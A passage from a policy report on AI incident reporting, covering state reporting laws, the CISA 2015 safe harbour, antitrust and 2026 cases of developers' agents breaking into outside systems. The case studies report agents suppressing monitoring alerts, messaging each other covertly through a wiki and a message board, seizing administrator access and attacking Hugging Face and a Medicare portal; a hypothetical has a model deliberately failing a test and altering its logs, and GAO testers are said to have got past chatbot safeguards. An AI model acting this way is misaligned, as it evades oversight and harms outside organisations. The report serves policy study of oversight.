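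The state laws allow reports with little detail. California and New York both specify a form with four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. Another developer could rarely fix a flaw using only that information.

California's 15 days also run from the discovery of the incident, so a firm has a reason to delay concluding that one occurred. New York's 72 hours start earlier, once a firm knows enough to reasonably believe there has been an incident. Fisher Phillips says this limit was among the most contentious points in the New York negotiations. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, add that firms can qualify their liability by separating what they controlled from what third parties controlled. This may make firms more willing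 to file reports, but the reports will probably be more guarded.

Firms also have to consider whether a report could be used against them. New York's office must consider sending incident reports to the attorney general, who can sue the developer. Neither state's reporting provisions bar officials from using a report against the firm that filed it. By contrast, CIRCIA, a 2022 statute, generally bars regulators from taking enforcement action based on information they obtained solely through a firm's report.

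California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, filed on 16 November, shows why firms worry about disclosing safety problems. The suit relies on laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices, not on SB 53. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), it cites OpenAI's own report that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. OpenAI says the state has singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. A competitor's lawyers could reasonably conclude that OpenAI would have been safer if it had published less.

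But the case also supports a legal duty to report. The Vanguard USA reported that the state complains OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages. If that is true, OpenAI was much less open in answering officials' questions than in what it chose to publish.

Critics also fear too many reports. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) says that companies told CISA its proposed rule would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents. That concern is reasonable when 316,000 organisations must report, but less so for a handful of AI developers. Even several hundred control incidents a year would be far fewer than the reports NASA's aviation system handles, although each might take much longer to analyse.

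The advice from law firms shows that lawyers will shape required reports, but not that voluntary reports would be better. Alder's lawyers would check a voluntary report too, and could advise against sending it at all. The objection to required reporting is stronger for near misses, because a regulator will rarely hear of one unless an insider is willing to report it.

### Combining duties with voluntary reports

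A law could therefore require reports of serious events and leave near misses to a voluntary, protected channel. Aviation works roughly this way. Aircraft operators must notify investigators of accidents, while pilots can report smaller mistakes to NASA in confidence.

CIRCIA requires companies to report substantial cyber incidents and extends the same legal protections to voluntary reports of smaller ones. The reporting requirement is not yet in force, so nobody knows whether it will make companies more or less willing to report voluntarily.

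No AI law in the table has a comparable protected channel for near misses. SB 53 encourages developers to report critical safety incidents that involve less advanced models, but those incidents must still meet the high threshold. Its public-records exemption covers reports of critical safety incidents, so a developer that volunteered a near miss could not be sure the report would stay private. SB 53 also requires large developers to send Cal OES regular confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. A summary might mention a near miss but does not have to.

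*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), by an expert group that Newsom commissioned, proposed a different mixture of mandatory and voluntary reporting. It recommended that developers be required to report harmful events and that users report them voluntarily, according to Mondaq's *California Releases Comprehensive Report For AI Governance*. Reports from users would help to reveal harm that a developer had missed or hidden. But this approach only distinguishes developers from users, and it would not by itself give a developer's engineers a protected way to report near misses.

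A system that combines required and voluntary reporting has to define which events must be reported, and firms would have a reason to classify serious events as near misses. A workable rule might require a report whenever an agent reaches a system outside the developer's control, even if it does no damage, and leave voluntary reporting for agents stopped before that point. A voluntary report should not excuse a firm from filing a required one.

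A centre would still depend on voluntary reports for much of the information it needs. Alder's prompting method has harmed nobody and involves no break-in, so none of the four laws would require Alder to tell anyone about it.

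## Does legal protection bring in more reports?

Alder, the imaginary developer whose prompting method defeats its own safeguards, does not have to report the method, so its lawyers will ask what risks a report could create. Supporters of a company safe harbour believe reducing those risks would bring in reports that firms now withhold. A simple model shows when that should work.

### The decision to report

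A firm that considers only its own interests will report if

b + r > p × L

Here b is the direct benefit of reporting, such as outside help with a repair, and r is the value of what others share in return. p is the probability that the report leads to legal harm, and L is the cost of that harm. Only the risk that the report adds counts towards p. If injured customers would find out and sue anyway, the firm doesn't save that money by staying silent.

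Suppose Alder puts b at $50,000 and r at $150,000, and expects a lawsuit or investigation to cost $20 million. Its lawyers think a report has a 2 per cent chance of causing one. A safe harbour would cut that chance to 0.5 per cent, but not to zero, because no statute removes the risk completely. These numbers are invented to show how easily the answer changes.

| Situation | Benefit | Expected cost of reporting | Does Alder report? |
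|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | $200,000 | 2% × $20 million = $400,000 | No |
| The safe harbour certainly applies | $200,000 | 0.5% × $20 million = $100,000 | Yes |
| Lawyers think it 60% likely to apply | $200,000 | 1.1% × $20 million = $220,000 | No |
| It certainly applies, but members receive all warnings whether or not they report | $50,000 | $100,000 | No |
| It certainly applies, but Alder also expects to lose $150,000 in sales | $200,000 | $100,000 + $150,000 = $250,000 | No |

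With these numbers, Alder reports only if its lawyers think the safe harbour is more than two-thirds likely to apply. If the law only arguably covers the report, Alder may therefore decide not to report, just as it would without the law.

The last two rows show that even a statute with no gaps has limits. It could not prevent the lost sales. And if the centre sends every warning to every member, Alder gets nothing extra for contributing, so r falls to zero. In that case, a rule that ties warnings to contributions might do more than another legal protection.

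A safe harbour also does least to encourage reports of the worst events. If one of Alder's agents had damaged a hospital, the legal cost might be $200 million. With a 5 per cent chance that reporting would lead to that cost, the expected cost would be $10 million. Cutting that chance by three-quarters, as before, would still leave an expected cost of $2.5 million, far more than the $200,000 benefit of reporting. Firms would report trivial problems anyway, so protection should matter mostly for problems of middling severity, which include many model flaws and near misses.

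Real companies probably report less than the model predicts, because the lawyer who approves a report may be blamed for a lawsuit, while the safety team gets the credit when a rival sends a useful warning.

### What the 2015 act protects

The main American attempt to make reporting less risky for companies is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015). Before Congress passed it, a company that reported a weakness risked exposing secrets to competitors, attracting antitrust scrutiny or facing a shareholder lawsuit, according to *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS. The article gives the example of the ILOVEYOU virus of May 2000, which an information-sharing body for financial firms learned of hours before the government did but did not report directly to the agencies. Fear of legal consequences may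 have been the reason, but such bodies were also very new, and this one may not have been in the habit of contacting the government.

The act lets a private company monitor its own systems for cybersecurity purposes, and share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with other companies and with government, even where another law would otherwise forbid it. Sharing is voluntary. The act also doesn't require a company that receives a warning to warn others or respond, which should make Alder's rivals less nervous about opening its message.

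The liability protection requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over sharing or receiving this information if the company followed the act's rules. It does not cover the underlying event. If an intruder steals patients' records because a developer was careless, the patients can still sue over the carelessness.

For information sent to the federal government, protection from lawsuits also depends on the channel used. CNAS explains that this protection applies to information sent through designated channels at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). A developer that emails the same details to CAISSI, the government's AI testing centre, could lose that protection while keeping some of the others. The act lets the president designate a second channel elsewhere, but not in the Pentagon or the NSA. This restriction complicates the reporting system that the Super Intelligence Force has asked a Pentagon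 official to build, and the Force's talks on legal protection would have to address it.

Under the antitrust exemption, competitors may exchange indicators and defensive measures, and help each other prevent or investigate a cybersecurity threat. The exemption does not cover price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts, or exchanging customer lists and future competitive plans.

The public-records exemption protects shared information from requests under the federal Freedom of Information Act and its state equivalents. If Alder's report qualifies, a journalist or a rival can't obtain it under these laws from the agency that received it. Sharing information also does not waive trade-secret protection or legal privilege.

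Federal, state and local regulators may not use the shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities or take enforcement action over them, though they may use it to inform cybersecurity rules. The meaning of "lawful" is open to dispute, because a regulator that brings a case usually believes the company broke the law. The provision also does not help a firm that publishes its own account of an incident, as OpenAI did before California sued it.

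In return, before sharing, companies must check for personal data and remove anything that they know identifies a specific person and that is not directly related to the threat. For a conventional attack, this may mean deleting a victim's name from an email. The logs of an AI incident can contain weeks of users' conversations, so checking them could take much longer and give a cautious firm another reason to delay sharing.

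All these protections depend on the definition of a cyber threat indicator, which covers information necessary to describe or identify things such as suspicious probing of a system, a method of defeating a security control, a security vulnerability, or the harm an incident caused. That definition relies on the definition of a cybersecurity threat, which is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or the information on it. An action that only breaks a consumer's terms of service does not count. PolicyRisk's *§1501 Definitions* shows that the act now takes these terms from a separate section of federal law, section 650 of title 6, so Congress could start there if it wanted to cover more AI reports.

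### Three AI reports against the definition

The act almost certainly covers a report of an attempt to steal a model's weights, such as when an intruder logs in with an engineer's stolen password and begins copying the files. The attempt threatens the confidentiality of information on a computer system, and the intruder's network address and methods are ordinary indicators. It makes no difference that the stolen file is an AI model and not a customer database.

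A thief can also copy much of what a model does without breaking in. In distillation, someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a competing model on the answers. The person asking may be a paying customer whose only offence is breaking the contract. CNAS wants Congress to explicitly protect the sharing of signs of distillation, such as unusual query patterns and coordinated extraction by many accounts. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, helped write the article. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs, but that the act would "absolutely" benefit from new ones.

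Alder's prompting method is harder to classify. Though a lawyer could call the model's refusals a security control and the method a way of defeating it, the act defines security controls as those that protect a system or its information, and a refusal to help with a bomb protects people elsewhere. In the spring of 2026, for example, staff of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, secretly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They got past the safeguards of all four and obtained plans for attacks that experts judged workable, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. The danger was to a hotel or an electrical substation, and nothing in FedScoop's account suggests that the developers' own computers or data were harmed.

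So a report of a method that extracts dangerous instructions probably falls outside the definition. The report would probably fall inside it if the same method made the model reveal another customer's files or run commands its operator had forbidden. Alder may not know at first which of these its method can do, so the safest approach would be to test whether the method also exposes data or system access, and to describe any such exposure in the report.

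The hardest case is a model that deceives its testers when there is no attacker. Suppose it deliberately fails a test of its hacking skills. The testers get a false result, but the model has not damaged the system or taken anything, so a report of the incident looks unprotected. The argument for protection is stronger if the model alters its activity logs to hide what it did, because the logs are information and the model has compromised their integrity. The definition doesn't mention a human attacker, but it does require an "unauthorised effort", and a court would have to decide whether software that nobody instructed can make one.

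These conclusions come from reading the act's wording, and no known court ruling or official guidance confirms them. CNAS notes that DHS last updated its guidance on the act in November 2025 and that the guidance does not mention AI. CNAS also agrees that the act may cover some AI reports and that companies can't tell which. In the model above, Alder's chance of protection would be near 60 per cent, and perhaps much lower.

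A contract could fill part of the gap. Mondaq advises companies to look for protection in the terms of participation if they are unsure whether the act covers their dealings with Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. An AI security centre could likewise promise in its membership agreement to keep reports confidential, and members could promise not to sue one another over them. The agreement would not bind anyone who had not signed it, such as an injured customer or a state attorney general.

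### Whether sharing grew under the act

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concluded that policies and actions under the act had "positively contributed" to sharing between the government and others. It also cites a 2023 review by the intelligence community's inspector general, which found that agencies' sharing of threat information was timely and adequate and that they had removed personal data first. Industry groups told Congress in March 2025 that the act had sped up their response to large incidents.

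This evidence is weaker than it looks. An agency can follow every rule in the act without receiving any reports that companies would otherwise have withheld. The industry groups benefit from the protection and want to keep it. Banks had shared warnings through their own centre for 16 years before the act existed, so such protection is not essential. CNAS says the act fuelled the growth of these centres. That may be true, but cyberattacks were also becoming more frequent and costly in those years, which would have encouraged firms to join anyway.

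The act also led DHS to build Automated Indicator Sharing, a programme through which computers at companies and agencies exchange indicators automatically. Its history suggests that legal protection alone does not ensure reports. In a 2024 audit, the department's inspector general found that the number of indicators shared through the programme had fallen by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, partly because a federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns. The inspector general also criticised CISA, the cybersecurity agency that runs the programme, for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors.

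The legal protections did not change during those two years, so they cannot explain the fall, and they could not prevent it either. In the model's terms, a company that finds an automated feed of little use has a low r, and may not connect even if the legal risk is close to zero. The count of indicators is a crude measure, since one good description of an attack can be more useful than a million outdated network addresses. But a programme that loses a major supplier and has no plan for finding others will struggle under any liability law.

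The inspector general then reviewed 2023 and 2024. HSToday's *OIG* reports that CISA had not finalised its plans for automated sharing after the act's expiry. CNAS says flaws in the programme's design have led critics to attack the whole act, which seems unfair because other parts of it protect companies when they talk to one another. An AI centre could avoid the same trouble by publishing how many reports led to a warning or a repair, instead of how much data it receives.

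### What happened when the protection lapsed

Congress gave the act a ten-year life and then let it expire twice, which created something close to an experiment. The protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Companies could still share information during the lapses, but the protections did not cover new activity.

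CNAS predicted that sharing would decline sharply if the safe harbours disappeared, and quoted a legislative staffer's estimate that the act's expiry would cut the flow of information by "maybe" 80 to 90 per cent. But in October 2026 Daniel, who co-wrote the article, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension, though the act's uncertain status had possibly discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more.

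Daniel's observation deserves some weight because he wants the act renewed and would have reason to report any damage. But it is one person's impression, and he gave no count of reports. The gaps were also a weak test of losing the protections. The longer one lasted six weeks, most people in Washington expected Congress to restore the law, and Senator Gary Peters introduced a bill during the gap that would have made the protections retroactive. Companies that already had contracts with each other could carry on under them. A permanent repeal might have much larger effects.

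His remark about newcomers matters more for AI. A bank's security team that has exchanged warnings for years knows its contacts and can rely on earlier legal advice. An AI developer that has never reported a model flaw to a national centre has neither, and its lawyers would first ask whether the protection will still exist next month. If uncertainty mostly deters first-time reporters, it would hurt an AI centre far more than an established ISAC.

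Daniel also noticed fewer alerts from CISA, which he attributed to lower staffing and funding. Fewer alerts would mean companies get less in return for their reports, whatever happens to the law.

GAO returned to the subject in November 2026 with *AI and Cybersecurity*, which drew on documents, interviews with officials, academics and companies, and a meeting of experts that lasted several days. Several of the experts named insufficient data sharing and fragmented regulation as key challenges, and better sharing of threat information is one of the report's 16 policy options. According to Bureaucracy Times, the report also includes experts' concern that uncertainty about liability is a key reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools voluntarily. The experts added that the 2015 act predates generative AI, which makes AI-specific threats difficult to report.

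The people who advise companies evidently think legal risk matters, and their advice partly determines what companies do. But their opinions can't show how many more reports a safe harbour would bring. To estimate that, researchers would have to compare similar firms with and without protection, or count the reports to one centre before and after a change in the law. The evidence so far suggests that protection helps a little in established networks, may help more with newcomers, and can't make a scheme succeed if contributors get nothing useful from it.

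### Where renewal stands

The act is due to expire again on 11 December 2026, after a stopgap funding bill extended it from 30 September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

A longer extension is most likely to come through the annual defence bill. Section 1706 of the House version would extend the act through 2035. Riley reports in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* that the House passed the bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. A vote to begin debate on the Senate version had failed eight days earlier. MeriTalk attributes that failure to Democrats, whose leader cited military action involving Iran and the bill's overall cost, so the future of the sharing law depends partly on unrelated disputes.

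Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long-term renewal of the law. He told Roll Call that he would support one if it included his amendment to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to the agency CISA's attempts during the Biden administration to influence how platforms moderated posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the agency with the law that shares its initials. CNAS says that Paul has also sought to remove the law's liability protections.

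The deadlock may ease in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. FedScoop reports that Senator Maggie Hassan is expected to lead the committee, and she has co-sponsored Peters's bill for a ten-year extension without changes. The protections could still lapse for a third time in the weeks between 11 December and the change of control.

If the act were simply renewed, Alder still would not know whether its report qualifies. According to MeriTalk, Section 1706 would add a definition of AI to the act, update the government's guidance on sharing and address AI that companies use strictly for cybersecurity. These changes seem to concern AI mainly as a tool for defending networks. Unless they also widen the meaning of a cybersecurity threat, the act would probably still not cover a model that gives a dangerous answer. Daniel suggests extending the current text for a medium term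 so that lawmakers have time to add the new kinds of information that AI companies will need to share. That would give firms some certainty now without keeping an outdated definition until 2035.

### Antitrust and safety findings

AI developers have a particular reason to want the definition settled. The act's antitrust exemption applies only to cybersecurity information, so anything outside the definition falls under ordinary American antitrust law, which forbids agreements between firms that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an information exchange against its harm to competition, but they can condemn an agreement to fix prices or limit output without doing so. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damage suffered, so even a small chance of losing can produce a large p × L.

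Sending the prompting method to rival safety teams should carry little antitrust risk, because the method is technical, contains no price information and helps each recipient improve its own product. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said, for similar reasons, that antitrust should not be a barrier to legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. The agencies were not writing about AI, but their reasoning also applies to many model flaws.

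The risk grows when a safety finding reveals commercial plans. If Alder tells competitors that a model due in March has unexpectedly strong biological skills, they learn about a product launch as well as a danger. The centre could reduce this risk by removing the launch date and the model's name, and by sending the finding only to people who have no say over prices or releases.

If Alder and the three rivals that share its flaw agreed to hold back new models until they had fixed it, the risk would be even greater, because they would have to persuade a court that safety justified restricting supply. The centre could instead send each firm the same warning and let each decide alone whether to delay, but some might then release models with the flaw anyway.

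Action against distillation raises a similar difficulty. Developers can probably share a copier's query patterns with little legal difficulty. But if they circulate the name of a suspected customer and all agree to cut it off, the customer may call that a boycott, which the 2015 act expressly excludes from protection. The exclusion has some merit, because a wrongly accused start-up could lose access to every leading model in a day.

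Firms can ask the Justice Department how it would regard a specific plan before they begin. A favourable answer would not prevent private plaintiffs from suing, and the department can change its position. Only Congress can grant a full exemption from antitrust law. An exemption limited to exchanges of model flaws, test results and repairs would cover most of what a centre does, and it would keep the existing exclusions for prices, customers and boycotts. Joint delays would need separate rules, perhaps requiring a public official to approve each one.

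The Frontier Model Forum's members have shared information despite the legal risk, though they needed about a year to settle the terms. Antitrust law seems to make cooperation slower and narrower, and it probably most affects small developers that can't afford a year of lawyers' time.

### Protection and negligence

The strongest objection to a company safe harbour is that it could reward carelessness. A developer that skimped on its test environment might let an agent escape, file a report and avoid paying for the damage. The victims would bear the cost, and competitors would see less reason to take precautions.

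The objection is right about some forms of protection. The first version of California's SB 813, for example, would have protected conduct by providing a defence against injury lawsuits. CISA 2015 instead protects the act of sharing information. A hospital damaged by Alder's agent could not sue Alder for telling the centre about the event, but it could still sue over the weak controls that allowed the event.

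Congress made a similar distinction for hospitals in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. When a hospital analyses an error and sends the analysis to a recognised safety organisation, patients' lawyers generally cannot obtain it, though they can still obtain the medical records. An AI centre could likewise keep a developer's analysis confidential while leaving the developer's original logs, test plans and internal messages available to courts. Victims would lose access to a summary by the firm's own engineers, which is a real loss when the logs run to millions of lines, although the engineers might never write that summary without protection.

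A safe harbour could also carry conditions like those of NASA's aviation reporting system, which sets a filing deadline and excludes deliberate acts. Like CIRCIA, it could protect only what regulators learn solely from the report, not facts that investigators find for themselves. For AI, lawmakers could also make protection conditional on the firm preserving the logs, warning anyone harmed and fixing the flaw within an agreed time. A firm that reported the same failure twice without fixing it would get no protection the second time.

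Two bills in Congress take different approaches to liability. One, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The other, Representative Morgan Luttrell's ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a board inside CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board could not regulate anyone, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

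The two bills could work together. Heavier liability gives developers a reason to prevent accidents, but makes them more afraid to admit one. If the Hawley–Murphy bill doubled Alder's possible loss to $40 million, the expected cost of a protected report would rise from $100,000 to $200,000, which would cancel the benefit of reporting. Lawmakers who increase penalties for accidents therefore need to protect reports more strongly or legally require developers to file them.

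Each condition has a drawback, because it gives the lawyers something else to doubt. If the safe harbour covered only firms that had taken "reasonable care", Alder could not know whether it qualified until a court had ruled, perhaps years later, and its estimate could easily drop below two-thirds. A filing deadline, a duty to keep logs and a duty to notify victims create less doubt, since a firm can check on the day it reports whether it has met them. The court hearing the lawsuit over the accident can still decide whether the firm took reasonable care, as it does now.

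## Do AI developers report serious incidents unprompted?

In 2026, AI agents from several leading developers got into other organisations' computers, and the reporting laws then in force probably covered few of these incidents. The developers could often have kept quiet, so their record that year is the best evidence so far of what they report voluntarily.

A developer can report an incident late because it was slow to notice it, or because it noticed but waited to tell anyone. Better monitoring shortens the first delay. Legal protection, deadlines and a known address for reports mostly shorten the second, so which remedy would help more depends on which delay was longer.

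| Incident (2026) | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When those affected learned | When the public learned | Who told the public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face detected it that week; OpenAI told it on 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, after 98 days | Australia's prime minister |
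| OpenAI and a German wiki | By June | Apparently before the activity stopped | Moderators noticed by June | By 7 September | Outside researchers |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | By 30 July | – | 30 July, after three to four months | Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini | May | By September | – | September, after three to five months | The press |

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

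On 19 July an internal alarm led OpenAI to investigate. Staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face about them on 20 July. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that OpenAI learned it was the attacker by trying to warn the victim. OpenAI disclosed its role to Hugging Face that day and to the public on 21 July. Late detection therefore accounted for nine of the ten days between the start of the break-in and the public announcement.

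OpenAI had missed a lot of activity. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working alone, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

But some of OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs much earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, one team noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June, an alarm led security staff to the hacking evaluation, but the team on call said there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. The responders took the system offline, made repairs and let the evaluations restart on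 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. That makes it hard to say when "OpenAI" knew. Members of one team could have described what they saw in May, but that knowledge had not reached the leaders handling the incident in July. This delay inside the company is a third kind, and a legal deadline that starts when the firm "discovers" an incident would leave plenty of room to argue about when the deadline began.

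OpenAI did make one prompt report in those weeks. On 6 July, a day after finding the compromised system, it told the software's maker about the vulnerability the agents had used. Software companies have long had a routine for such reports. Nobody outside OpenAI heard about the agents' behaviour for another fourteen days, although it mattered more to other AI developers than the vulnerability did.

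The team that saw the problem in May could have reported it to a national centre that accepted near misses, provided OpenAI let its staff report or the centre protected those who did. A centre might also have matched the two companies' evidence sooner. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server, according to OpenAI, and OpenAI had its own records of the compromised system. If both companies had filed reports by 17 July, an analyst could perhaps have connected them before 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

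But OpenAI could have made the largest improvement itself. It had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and was not running it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The company has an interest in saying that its existing tools would have worked, but in saying so it also admits that it was not using them.

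Most of what is known about the delay comes from OpenAI. Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at the company. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. The scope excluded the earlier events in training and OpenAI's own investigation, so they did not check the company's account of who knew what. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

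The investigators also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, a problem any centre would share. They say this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, these could take weeks or months and would follow narrower inquiries to establish basic facts.

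### The Australian Medicare portal

Both delays are clearest in the Medicare case, because parliament has published the correspondence. On 18 June, US time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public parts of a statistics portal. Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance scheme, did not notice. OpenAI noticed only when it reviewed old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack.

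Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on the tabled documents, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, Australian time, 84 days after the break-in. OpenAI therefore took up to 55 days, about two-thirds of the delay, to detect the incident, then waited at least 29 more before telling the agency.

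The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked it once a day and read the message on the afternoon of 11 September. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, the same day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details a week after that. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator only heard about it nine days after the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public on 24 September.

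On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a parliamentary inquiry two reasons for his company's part of the delay. He said that OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*), and that staff had seen the matter as a technical one and so looked for technical contacts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). Kwon apologised and drew the lesson that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

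Neither reason is fear of a lawsuit, which a company safe harbour is meant to relieve. A witness apologising to a parliament might well leave out such a fear. But if Kwon's account is complete, OpenAI needed a rule about when to send a first notice and somebody to send it to, rather than immunity.

A centre could have supplied a short preliminary form and a duty officer with a list of counterparts abroad. The form, asking only for the system affected, the date and a contact, would have removed the reason to wait for the full facts. The officer would have got the warning to someone senior in Canberra on the first day. Together they might have removed most of the last 29 days before the email and some of the fortnight after it, but they would not have shortened the first 55 days.

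The case also shows how much outsiders depend on what a developer chooses to disclose. Albanese said the agent had written files to a government server, and Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) observed at the time that OpenAI's published account did not confirm this. OpenAI's private email to the agency, which came out later, does say that the agent created a small test file on the server and read it back, a detail OpenAI left out of its public account.

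### A wiki, and the other developers

The strongest sign that a developer knew of an incident and didn't report it involves OpenAI, whose agents had been using a small German wiki to exchange messages. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. The agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI's web addresses looked at the site. According to Fortune (2026), the outside researchers who reconstructed these events concluded that OpenAI's employees had probably found out and shut the agents down. Fortune describes an "apparent decision not to disclose it".

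There is only circumstantial evidence that anyone at OpenAI decided to keep the matter quiet. A visit from an OpenAI address shows that someone or something at the company looked at the wiki, and the timing suggests why the agents stopped. The employees may have thought a defaced wiki too trivial to report. A report in June would still have been useful, because a month later agents from the same company organised an attack through similar messages. The moderators had the evidence in June, so a centre that took reports from anyone could have received it without waiting for OpenAI.

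Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, some as far back as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic was the first to make these break-ins public, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. The dates don't show whether Anthropic had known since April. It told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar break-ins at Australian government sites. If a similar review uncovered the April break-ins, Anthropic was late to detect them.

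Anthropic's tests were going wrong from April, and OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet in May. The two competitors apparently did not know they had the same kind of problem. An early report from either could have prompted the other to check its own test environments, which is the best argument in this case for an exchange between developers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson asking for stronger, shared standards on how developers build and secure such environments.

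Meta's case came in August. In September, after a press report, Google confirmed an incident that had involved its Gemini model in May. That confirmation was not an unprompted report, regardless of when Google learned of the incident. But if Google had only just noticed it, a centre would have needed a report from whoever the incident affected.

By November, CNA was describing a pattern in which developers disclosed break-outs by their agents, often weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

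### What companies had promised

Most of these developers had already promised to share this sort of information. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. The second was to share information with other companies and governments about safety concerns, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether 16 signatories had kept their word. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company scored one point per indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met that indicator. They ignored leaks and press reports. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent and Apple lowest with 13 per cent.

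Four of the indicators cover information sharing: whether the company shares information with other companies, whether it shares information with governments, whether it has a forum or other mechanism for doing so, and whether that forum passes on information about risks. A company could earn all four points without ever reporting an incident, because the indicators don't measure how often or how quickly it shares information, or whether it shares its own failures. A company that warned its rivals privately and published nothing about it would score zero.

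The six highest scores all went to members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own sharing body. These may be the more conscientious companies, but the Forum's published descriptions also help to prove that a forum exists, which earns them at least one point and possibly more.

OpenAI had the best score in the study but later took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare portal, which suggests that such a score is a poor guide to incident reporting. Wang and colleagues did not claim to measure incident reporting. Their main criticism of the commitments was that nobody had set up a way to monitor them, and they recommend requiring companies to publish evidence of what they did within a fixed period, such as six months. The September 2026 accord at least provides for outside auditors, though it is no more enforceable than the commitments.

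### Two readings of 2026

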